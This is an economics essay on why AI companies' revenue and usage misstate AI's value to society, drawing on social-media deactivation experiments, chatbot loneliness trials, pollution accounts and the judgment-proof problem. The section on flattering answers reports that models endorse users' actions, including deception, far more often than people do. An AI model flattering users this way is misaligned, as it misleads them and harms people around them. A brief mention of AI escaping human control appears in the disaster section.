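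They suggest that people might demand more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, which would make the yearly totals too low. Someone can put off planning a holiday for a month but not for a year. But people who went without AI for a year would have time to find other ways of doing things, so the second month might be easier than the first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out the possibility that people lose skills by relying on AI, and what they call "digital addiction". Addiction is a particular problem for this method because a user who can't stop would also refuse large offers to give up AI, which the survey would count as a large benefit.

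## Usage, habit and the evidence from social media

Usage might seem a better sign of benefit than revenue, because it includes people who pay nothing. Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would presumably stop if they got nothing out of it. The time they spend on it also suggests that they value it, since they could spend that time on something else.

Even for a purely helpful product, more use can mean worse service. If a chatbot takes six attempts to fix a spreadsheet that it could have fixed in one, the user sends six messages instead of one, and the company can report six times the usage for the same spreadsheet.

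People can also use a product heavily without gaining from it. They may use it more than they want to, like someone who finishes a bag of crisps she meant to save. They may be wrong about what is good for them and feel no conflict, like smokers before anyone knew that smoking causes cancer. Or they may use it only because others do. When the front rows stand at a concert, everyone behind has to stand to see the stage, and the audience ends up less comfortable with the same view as before.

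Economists have looked for all of this in social media, which had billions of users long before chatbots did.

### Using more than intended

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded the time that about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want it more later, and a self-control problem, where she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance.

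To look for habits, researchers offered a random group of people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

To look for self-control problems, researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, which in most cases they could not override immediately. People who are happy with their screen time have no reason to restrict it this way, and nobody was paid to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day.

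The long-run effect should be larger, because using an app less today also weakens the temptation to use it tomorrow. Taking this into account, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that people without self-control problems would use these apps 48 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 31%. By that estimate, people use the apps about 45% more than they would choose to.

The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, and people who sign up for a study of screen time may worry about it more than most. However, reweighting the sample to look more like the US population raised the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, people would still choose to spend more than two thirds of the time they now spend on these apps.

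Self-control problems can lower, as well as raise, the payment people ask for to give something up. Someone who wants to cut down may ask for less because the offer also helps her quit. In the experiment, 24% of participants said they placed a higher value on being paid to reduce their use because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues tested whether people misjudge what Facebook does for them. They asked American users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100. They then paid a random group to deactivate, drawn from the roughly 1,700 people who would accept about that much or less.

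Leaving the platform freed up an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to just ahead of 54% of it.

Some people seem to have learned from the break. Weeks after it ended, they were using the Facebook app about 23% less than the control group, and they wanted up to 14% less money to stay away for another four weeks. But they still asked for most of the original amount. If the $100 had been mainly a mistake, people who had just spent a month feeling slightly better without Facebook should have asked for far less.

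Users may also have wanted things from Facebook that a mood survey doesn't measure. Someone can reasonably put up with a little more anxiety to keep in touch with a sister abroad.

A much larger experiment found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The average psychological intervention improves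 emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

Data from participants' phones help explain why the effects were so small. Participants spent most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps, and provides little evidence about life without social media. It was also a joint project with Meta, which owns both platforms, though the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

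Other experiments have not found larger effects. A meta-analysis of ten earlier trials of social media abstinence, with 4,674 participants in total, found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. The World Happiness Report (2026) concludes that social media make "many of their users more anxious and depressed", which may be true even if the average effect is tiny. These experiments give little reason to think that the typical user is badly mistaken about Facebook.

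### A product that its users wish did not exist

All of these experiments asked people to leave while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, also asked what people would want if everyone left together. They surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram in 2023, with real money at stake. Their average results for current users, over four weeks, were:

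| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student quits after others have been paid to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of consumer surplus for a free product. The drop in the second row is expected, since a social network is less useful with fewer people on it. The last row has the opposite sign because the average student, who needed money to quit alone, would have paid for everyone to quit.

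Both answers can be rational. Let *u*(1) be what a student gains from using TikTok while others use it, and *u*(0) what she gains from not using it while others do. Both are relative to a world where nobody uses it. The usual surveys measure the difference between them:

consumer surplus = *u*(1) − *u*(0).

Her gain from TikTok's existence is *u*(1). Her consumer surplus, *u*(1) − *u*(0), equals that gain if *u*(0) is zero, meaning that other people's use doesn't affect her when she stays off the app. But if everyone else discusses videos she hasn't seen, *u*(0) is negative, and subtracting a negative number makes her consumer surplus larger than her gain.

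The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if TikTok did not exist (*u*(1) = −$24), but she would be $79 worse off if she were the only one without it (*u*(0) = −$79). She keeps using it to avoid the larger loss, and the $55 difference is counted as her consumer surplus. A hundred students like her would appear to gain $5,500 from four weeks of TikTok but would actually lose $2,400.

Students who don't use the apps are also worse off because of them. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 83% of those without TikTok and 56% of those without Instagram were willing to pay something for a campus-wide deactivation. Among users who wished the platforms didn't exist, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram.

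This means companies can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't have a product, as well as by improving it. Bursztyn and his co-authors mention the green bubbles in which iPhones show messages from Android phones. The colour may sell iPhones because teenagers dread being the green one in the group, even if it doesn't improve anyone's phone.

Much larger positive estimates of social media's value are compatible with these results because they measure something different. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 Americans and found that users valued access to Facebook at $101 a month on average, Instagram at $91, LinkedIn at $87 and X at $78. It concludes that each platform generates between $53 billion and $215 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States. The survey asked people about leaving while everyone else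 stayed, as in the first row of the table. If other people's use of a platform makes life worse for those who leave, part of each total is the value of avoiding a harm that the platform creates.

### How far to trust the trap

Bursztyn and his co-authors anticipated the objections that students might have disliked big technology companies, or wanted to stop other people staring at their phones. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which shouldn't make non-users feel left out. Students valued these apps less when the question was about everyone, but the value stayed large and positive, and only 5% preferred a world without them. So the method does not make every product look bad, although some of the drop for TikTok may come from the way the question works.

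The sample is a bigger limitation. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and people willing to leave an app may like it less. College students may also care more than most adults about what others on campus have seen.

The researchers would carry out the campus-wide deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%, so the question was not entirely hypothetical. Those who thought it more likely were even more in favor of getting rid of the platforms.

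In the second row of the table, students wanted $39 to leave TikTok even when many others were leaving. Taken literally, the results mean that TikTok is worth $39 to a student when most of the campus has abandoned it and −$24 when everyone is on it, which is odd for a social network. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having things that others lack. Students may instead have treated the final question as a vote on what would be good for the campus rather than as a purchase for themselves.

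The two platforms also rank differently on the simpler survey question. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay to remove it from campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures are 46% and 57%. A student could want a four-week break from TikTok without wanting it abolished, but the reason the platforms switch places is less clear.

The direction of the result is still convincing, at least for students. On every measure, a large minority or a majority wished the apps did not exist, and almost nobody wished the same about maps. The dollar amounts are much less certain, and Instagram's −$6 is close enough to zero that a different sample could easily give a positive figure.

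### Harmful products in GDP

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) used these results to estimate how AI could raise GDP while making people worse off. He points out that some new tasks AI makes possible may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. A company that uses AI to find compulsive gamblers and show them betting adverts still earns revenue and adds to GDP.

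According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, Acemoglu calculates that harmful new tasks that raised GDP by 2% would lower welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%. The ratio matches an early version of the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, in which students needed an average of $53 across the two platforms to quit alone and would have paid $19 for everyone to quit. Dividing 19 by 53 gives a loss of about 36 cents per dollar, and 36% of 2% is 0.72%.

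With the later figures in the table, the averages are $51 and $15, and the loss falls to about 0.59%. Either way, the calculation treats the amount students would need to be paid to quit as if it were revenue. TikTok and Instagram are free to use and make money from advertisers, so their actual revenue per user may be far from $53.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. This is fair, but the post also notes that he leaves new tasks out of his final estimate of AI's effect on productivity. The 0.72% figure is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. It shows that a product can raise GDP and lower welfare even when GDP is calculated correctly and no one breaks the law.

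Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) doubts that the trap applies to AI at all. It asks whether anyone uses Midjourney, an image generator, because their friends do while wishing it didn't exist, or whether people find it "great fun". Fun seems the better explanation for making pictures at home. The trap is more plausible where people compete, as when a student uses a chatbot because her classmates do and the teacher grades on a curve, or when job applicants all feel obliged to send AI-written letters.

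### Answers that people like too much

Chatbots give people another way to misjudge what is good for them. Someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother may prefer to be told that she was, whether or not it is true.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve it. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

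A company that trained its models to maximise return visits would therefore be rewarded for giving worse advice. Its usage would rise, and a survey of its users would probably find that they valued the product more. Neither figure would include the brother, who never used the chatbot.

The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly after reading the answers. They don't show how many relationships suffer, and models have changed since 2025. But the conflict between what users prefer and what helps them will remain as long as people like being told they are right.

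### Chatbots and loneliness

Most trials of chatbots and well-being have looked at loneliness, and their results differ. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, whichever group they were in.

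The finding about heavy users is weak evidence of harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of using one.

In a larger French trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Fortune (2026), which puts the number of participants at 12,365, reports that the first group still enjoyed the conversations.

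This is the best evidence so far that people can like a chatbot while it makes them worse off. But the researchers told participants to have these conversations. People who choose to confide in a chatbot may get more out of it than people who never would, so voluntary users could be harmed less or even benefit.

Some studies do find that chatbots reduce loneliness. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to an AI companion did so about as well as talking to another person. A possible explanation for the conflict is that the relief is short-lived, and a person who feels better after an evening with a chatbot may be lonelier after a month of such evenings.

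*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either talking to a chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or keeping a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot reduced negative mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely. They were also the most likely to continue after the study ended, so in this case people's choices about what to keep using were a good guide to what had helped them.

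### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the experiment that paid ChatGPT users $40 a week to stop, is closer to the Facebook studies. It assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after they could use AI again. They also saw more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

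Most of these people did not use ChatGPT for companionship. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Several participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for, such as recipes and ideas for work.

If this explanation is right, users can judge a chatbot's answers well and still misjudge its effect on their lives. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken compares its answer with the one his mother would have given. He may not think about the phone call they would have had, because he only wanted a cooking time, and he has no reason to miss it until he notices that they speak less often.

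The effect is small, however, and the evidence for it is not very strong. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. This could bias the comparison, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for it. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Everyone in the study had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, so the study leaves out the people who value AI most.

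The study also did not measure what people lost by giving up AI. They spent about as much time working as before, but may have got less done. If a freelance translator feels slightly less lonely without AI but finishes a third fewer pages, it is not clear that the translator is better off.

These trials all change one person's use while everyone else's stays the same, so they could not detect a trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues found. If the participants' friends had also stopped asking chatbots for recipes, the participants might have received more calls as well as making more.

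### Character.AI

Character.AI was a success by the usual measures of usage and valuation. It let people talk to AI versions of celebrities, fictional characters and invented companions. In March 2023, investors led by Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm valued it at $1 billion. It later attracted about 20 million monthly users, many of them teenagers, who often talked to their characters for hours.

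Families then sued the company over the deaths of underage users. One of the first cases concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a character he had become attached to. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

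The winning bid for the platform at its bankruptcy auction in December was just over $32 million, about 3% of the 2023 valuation, according to the company's announcement. The sale still needed court approval. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). These intimate conversations had made people use the service so much, and creditors might now profit from selling them.

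Character.AI's fall in value from $1 billion to $32 million is no better a measure of the harm it did than its earlier rise was of its benefit. The company had also lost its founders to Google in 2024, and its users paid little. Many of them presumably enjoyed the product, and they got no less out of it on the day the company went bankrupt. The families could sue because a death is easy to see and the chat logs were available. Thousands of teenagers who slept badly or saw less of their friends would have had no such case, and their loss would never have appeared in the company's accounts.

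### Where the comparison with social media fails

Most people don't use general chatbots the way Character.AI's users did. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* cites a study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which about 29% were for practical guidance, 24% for information and 24% for help with writing. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI also found that emotional use was rare when it analyzed nearly 40 million interactions as part of a joint project with the MIT Media Lab.

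Practical tasks have an end, unlike a TikTok feed. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula stops when it works. She can often tell whether the formula is right, and it is worth about as much to her whether or not her friends use chatbots. In these respects ChatGPT is more like the navigation apps, which students valued even when asked about everyone's use rather than only their own.

Social media companies and AI labs that sell subscriptions also have different incentives. TikTok and Instagram show more adverts the longer people stay. A lab that charges a flat $20 a month earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing. The need for renewals may still give it reason to flatter customers, but it has little reason to prolong their conversations. OpenAI has more reason to do so with its free users, who now see adverts.

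The 1.9% can still be a lot of people. If one in fifty of ChatGPT's weekly users turned to it mainly for emotional support, that would be 24 million people, more than Character.AI ever had in a month. The average effect on all users could be clearly positive while some of the heaviest users were doing badly. If we measured benefit by total usage, we would conclude that these heavy users benefited most.

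In the households that Blank and colleagues studied, people used the time they saved on practical tasks for online leisure, including social media. An hour saved on a tax form benefits someone who spends it on a hobby she loves. But if she spends it on an app she wishes nobody had, the usual measures will still count the hour as a benefit twice, once when she saves it and once when she uses the app.

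## Effects on people who are not customers

The third premise of the argument from revenue is that AI does little harm to people outside the sale. Prices can't confirm this, because only the buyer and the seller have to agree on them. If the baker's van wakes the neighbours at four in the morning, they could in principle pay the baker to deliver later or demand money for their lost sleep, and either would affect the price of bread. A few households might manage this, but smoke from a power station reaches millions of people who each lose a few dollars and can't tell where the smoke came from, so they will never negotiate over it.

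The lost sleep is a negative externality, while a benefit to outsiders, such as the smell of fresh bread, is a positive one. (Electricity bills and wages also affect outsiders, but what one person loses through a changed price somebody else usually gains.)

In the earlier example of a hundred possible buyers, an AI service priced at $20 a month has revenue of $1,600 and creates $4,400 of surplus for the company and its 80 subscribers. If each subscription also harms outsiders by $60 a month, the total harm is $4,800 and society loses $400. If each subscription helps outsiders by $60 instead, society gains $9,200, but the company's revenue is the same.

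Even the harmful version is worth having in smaller amounts. Each subscription costs society $65: $5 to supply it and $60 in harm. If the company had to pay for the harm and charged $65, 35 people would still subscribe, and society would gain about $610 a month. At $20, another 45 people subscribe, although the service is worth less to each of them than the $65 it costs society.

### Industries that do more damage than they add

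Nordhaus, whose estimate of innovators' profits Andreessen cites, also helped measure how much American industries harm outsiders. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) compares the damage from each industry's air pollution in 2002 with its value added, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other industries. Value added consists mainly of wages and profits.

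They used a computer model of how pollution spreads from 10,000 sources across the country. After calculating the damage from all emissions in 2002, they added one ton of one pollutant at one source and ran the model again. The increase in damage was the harm done by that extra ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at every source and multiplied each result by the tons of that pollutant the source emitted.

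Most of the damage came from early deaths. Economists price these deaths by looking at how much money people want in return for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each need $600 extra to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they need $6 million for one expected death. Muller and colleagues used this figure for an average worker and a lower one for older people, who have fewer years to lose.

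Total damage came to $184 billion, and in seven industries it was clearly larger than value added:

| Industry | Damage per $1 of value added |
|---|---|
| Waste incineration | $6.72 |
| Oil-fired power stations | $5.13 |
| Sewage treatment | $4.69 |
| Coal-fired power stations | $2.20 |
| Stone quarrying | $1.89 |
| Marinas | $1.51 |
| Petroleum and coal products (excluding refineries) | $1.35 |

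Coal-fired power stations did by far the most harm. They caused $53 billion of damage and added about $24 billion to GDP.

The country may still be better off with these industries, because value added leaves out consumer surplus. A city, for example, would pay far more than its current sewage fees rather than go without sewage treatment. Muller and colleagues also point out that prices would change if industries had to pay for their pollution. They blame coal's high ratio mainly on weak emissions limits, which suggests burning less coal, and burning it more cleanly, rather than closing every plant at once.

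The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. Coal's damage per dollar of value added ranges from 78 cents, if an average worker's life is valued at $2 million, to $5.63, if every death is valued at $6 million whatever the person's age. With the $2 million figure, only incinerators, oil-fired power stations and sewage works still do more damage than they add in value. The ranking of industries hardly changes, so the study is better evidence of which industries harm outsiders most than of how much harm they do.

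### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Ride-hailing is a closer comparison with AI than sewage is, because it was also a popular new technology that attracted huge investment. Economists have measured both how much Uber benefits its riders and how it affects other people.

*Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) used Uber's price increases at busy times to estimate how much riders were willing to pay. Uber rounded these increases, so two riders could see different prices under almost identical conditions, and the paper compared how often such riders booked a trip. From almost 50 million observations, it estimated that the basic service, UberX, gave American riders $6.8 billion of consumer surplus in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar they spent.

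The gain was smaller in New York, where Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, estimated it at 72 cents per dollar spent on Uber and Lyft. Their model lets riders switch to taxis and public transport, which are unusually good substitutes there.

Researchers disagree much more about the effect on outsiders. Ride-hailing can prevent deaths by giving drunk people another way home, but it can also cause them by putting more cars on the road. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that deaths rose and put the cost of the increase at $9.5 billion a year, which would exceed what riders gained.

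*Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) found the opposite, estimating that ride-hailing had cut American traffic deaths by 4%, a benefit worth between $2.3 billion and $5.4 billion a year. A later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), puts the fall at 5.4% in areas where ride-hailing operates and the benefit at $6.8 billion.

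Earlier studies mostly compared cities before and after Uber arrived, which treats a city with twenty Uber drivers the same as one with twenty thousand. Anderson and Davis had Uber's monthly trip data for each neighbourhood, so they could check whether deaths fell where and when people actually took rides. The drop in deaths was concentrated at night and at weekends, when people drink most. The detailed data and this timing make their result more convincing, although Uber supplied the data and had the most to gain from the result.

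Riders gained $6.8 billion. Adding the effect on deaths gives a net loss of $2.7 billion under one estimate and a net gain of $13.6 billion under the other. These totals are rough because they combine different years and leave out drivers and shareholders. They may also count some safety benefits twice, since some of the people saved were riders, who may already have considered their own safety in what they were willing to pay. But riders' spending in 2015, about $4.3 billion by Cohen and colleagues' figures, is the same whichever estimate of deaths is used.

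Studies of congestion also conflict. Li, Hong and Zhang (2016) found that traffic improved in American cities after Uber arrived. Erhardt and colleagues (2019) estimated that weekday delays in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by only 22% without ride-hailing. Both could be right about the places they studied. After years of research, economists still can't agree on whether some of ride-hailing's main effects on people who don't use it are good or bad, and ride-hailing is much simpler than AI.

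### Pollution from data centres

In the 2011 pollution accounts, the damage from America's information industry rounds to zero. The accounts attribute pollution to the power station that emits it, not to the people who use the electricity. Two later studies trace power station pollution to the data centres that use the electricity.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimate that American data centres caused $6.7 billion of harm to people's health in 2023 (range $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion), including about 430 early deaths. Data centres spent about $15 billion on electricity that year, so the harm came to about 44 cents for each dollar spent on power. They project harm of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028, depending on how fast demand grows. These totals cover all computing in data centres, including AI, bank records and video streaming.

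Han and colleagues assume that if data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, they cause 5% of the pollution from its power stations. They then use a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency to estimate where the pollution goes and how many people it makes ill. The model's emissions data reflect the regulations of May 2018, so changes since then could make the true figure higher or lower than the estimate. They also had to guess how often data centres run their diesel backup generators, and assumed that these emit 10% of what their permits allow.

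The cost in 2023 averaged $47 per American household, but it was about seven times as high in the worst-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal-fired power stations supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

Some of this harm would be cheap to avoid. Han and colleagues simulated moving work between one technology company's 13 American locations. The schedule with the lowest electricity bill cost the company $715 million and caused $416 million of harm to health. The schedule with the least harm cost $741 million and caused $290 million. The company could prevent $127 million of harm to other people by spending about $27 million more, but it would pay the whole cost and receive almost none of the benefit. The simulation is only illustrative, and it assumes that each site can handle up to 50% more work than usual.

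Nicholas Muller, who co-wrote the 2011 accounts, applies the same approach to about 2,800 data centres in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026). He estimates that they caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. About $20 billion of this comes from greenhouse gases, which Han and colleagues left out. The estimate assumes that a ton of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm, mostly in the future. At $50 a ton, the total falls to $9.9 billion.

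The other $4.6 billion is damage from local air pollution. It is smaller than Han and colleagues' figure for 2023, even though data centres used about 40% more electricity in 2025. Muller's estimate per unit of electricity is about half as large as theirs, which may partly be because he counts only deaths and uses newer emissions data. These two careful studies differ this much even though air pollution from power stations is probably the easiest of AI's external harms to measure.

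Nationally, the damage equals about 5% of what the data-processing industry adds to GDP. In North Dakota, it is more than five times what the industry adds there, but the work done in the state probably earns money for offices elsewhere, which this comparison leaves out. California produces 37% of the industry's GDP but causes only 2% of the damage.

National averages can also hide severe local pollution. Some AI companies have installed their own gas turbines to get power sooner, and *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that one such site created a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines.

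### Questions that programmers no longer ask in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Programmers posted 207,204 questions there in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

ChatGPT caused only part of this decline. Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, and new users had long complained of a hostile reception. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These included Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because early versions were bad at mathematics.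 Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The true effect was probably larger, since some people on the other sites must have used ChatGPT too.

People who ask a chatbot instead of asking publicly presumably get a faster and more polite answer, and that gain is part of consumer surplus. Later readers lose, because thousands of people can find a public answer, while a private one usually helps only the person who asked.

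Readers would have lost little if ChatGPT had replaced only simple questions that others had asked many times before, but the number of advanced questions probably fell too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that easy questions disappeared fastest. Among questions about the programming language Python, the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8% between two years before ChatGPT's release and three years after it. Over the same period, the total number of questions shrank rapidly. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

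Other public sources of knowledge show milder versions of the same pattern. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) cites evidence that Wikipedia articles lost more readers and edits if they overlapped with what ChatGPT could answer. *Coding Alone?* found that the link between people's output and their participation in public discussion had weakened on the code-sharing site GitHub.

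This loss is hard to value in dollars and may be small. Later readers can ask a chatbot too, and AI agents can increasingly work out answers by reading a program's documentation and testing code. The loss is likely to be greatest for new or obscure problems whose solutions are not in the models' training data. It could also weaken competition. Any company could train a model on Stack Overflow's public answers, but as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, conversations with a private chatbot belong to the company that runs it.

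Stack Overflow's volunteers also created a large positive externality for the labs. They wrote millions of answers under licences that allowed reuse, and those answers became some of the most useful training data for models that write code.

### Fraud and other misuse

An AI company earns as much revenue from a criminal's subscription as from anyone else's. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. Even a very expensive AI subscription would cost a tiny fraction of what Arup lost.

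The stolen money is a transfer, but society also loses the effort that goes into committing the crime and preventing the next one. Most of this burden falls on people who were never robbed, as banks add checks, companies train their staff, and people waste time verifying genuine calls from their boss.

To estimate total losses from AI-enabled fraud, researchers would need to know which frauds used AI and which would have worked without it, and victims often can't tell. AI also prevents fraud, for example when a card company's software spots a suspicious payment, so the net effect could be much smaller than the gross losses.

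The harm from propaganda is even harder to value. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned in October. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. Counting banned accounts or fake articles would overstate the effect of these campaigns, because most propaganda persuades hardly anyone.

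### Disasters larger than a company

Courts can make a company pay for harming outsiders, which gives it a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It matters most for the worst disasters, such as terrorists starting a pandemic with an AI system's help or an AI system escaping human control.

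Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion can add $20 billion to its value by releasing a new model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $30 trillion of damage, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. The expected damage is $30 billion, so the release makes society worse off on average unless customers gain more than $10 billion from it. But the owners can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is only $1.5 billion and they gain $18.5 billion on average.

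If the disaster were ten times worse, the expected damage would rise to $300 billion, but the owners' calculation would not change. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. These probabilities are invented, and experts disagree enormously about the real ones. But at any probability above zero, owners stand to lose less than society does, as long as the damage could exceed what the company is worth.

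Labs still have reasons to avoid disasters. Their staff and shareholders could be harmed like anyone else, and a company that survived an accident could lose customers and face lawsuits. But an executive who weighs the danger to herself and her family is counting only a few of the people at risk.

Compulsory insurance would put some of this risk into the price of AI, because insurers would charge a reckless lab more. It would work best for medium-sized accidents, since insurers can go bankrupt too, and none could pay $30 trillion.

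Revenue is also a poor measure of the benefit when AI prevents a disaster. If a model helped scientists stop a pandemic in its first week, billions of people would benefit without knowing they had been in danger, while the AI company might earn a few million dollars from the scientists' subscriptions.

### Benefits to people who pay nothing

Better hurricane forecasts are among the clearest benefits of AI to people who are not customers. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, through early September 2026, the DeepMind model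 predicted the paths of that season's storms up to 30% better than the center's official forecasts at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

The weather center gives its forecasts away. An extra day of warning can let a hospital move its patients before the roads flood, and a more accurate forecast of a storm's path means that fewer people evacuate for a storm that misses them. If 100,000 people stay home instead of each spending $500 on petrol and hotels, they save $50 million. No AI company earns any of that money, and the hotels lose revenue.

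Part of the value of any forecast comes from older models, satellites and human forecasters, so only the improvement should be attributed to AI. A warning also helps only if people act on it. DeepMind's hurricane model shows that AI can do a lot of good without earning much, but it is a specialised system quite unlike a chatbot, so it isn't evidence that the labs' best-selling products also do a lot of good.

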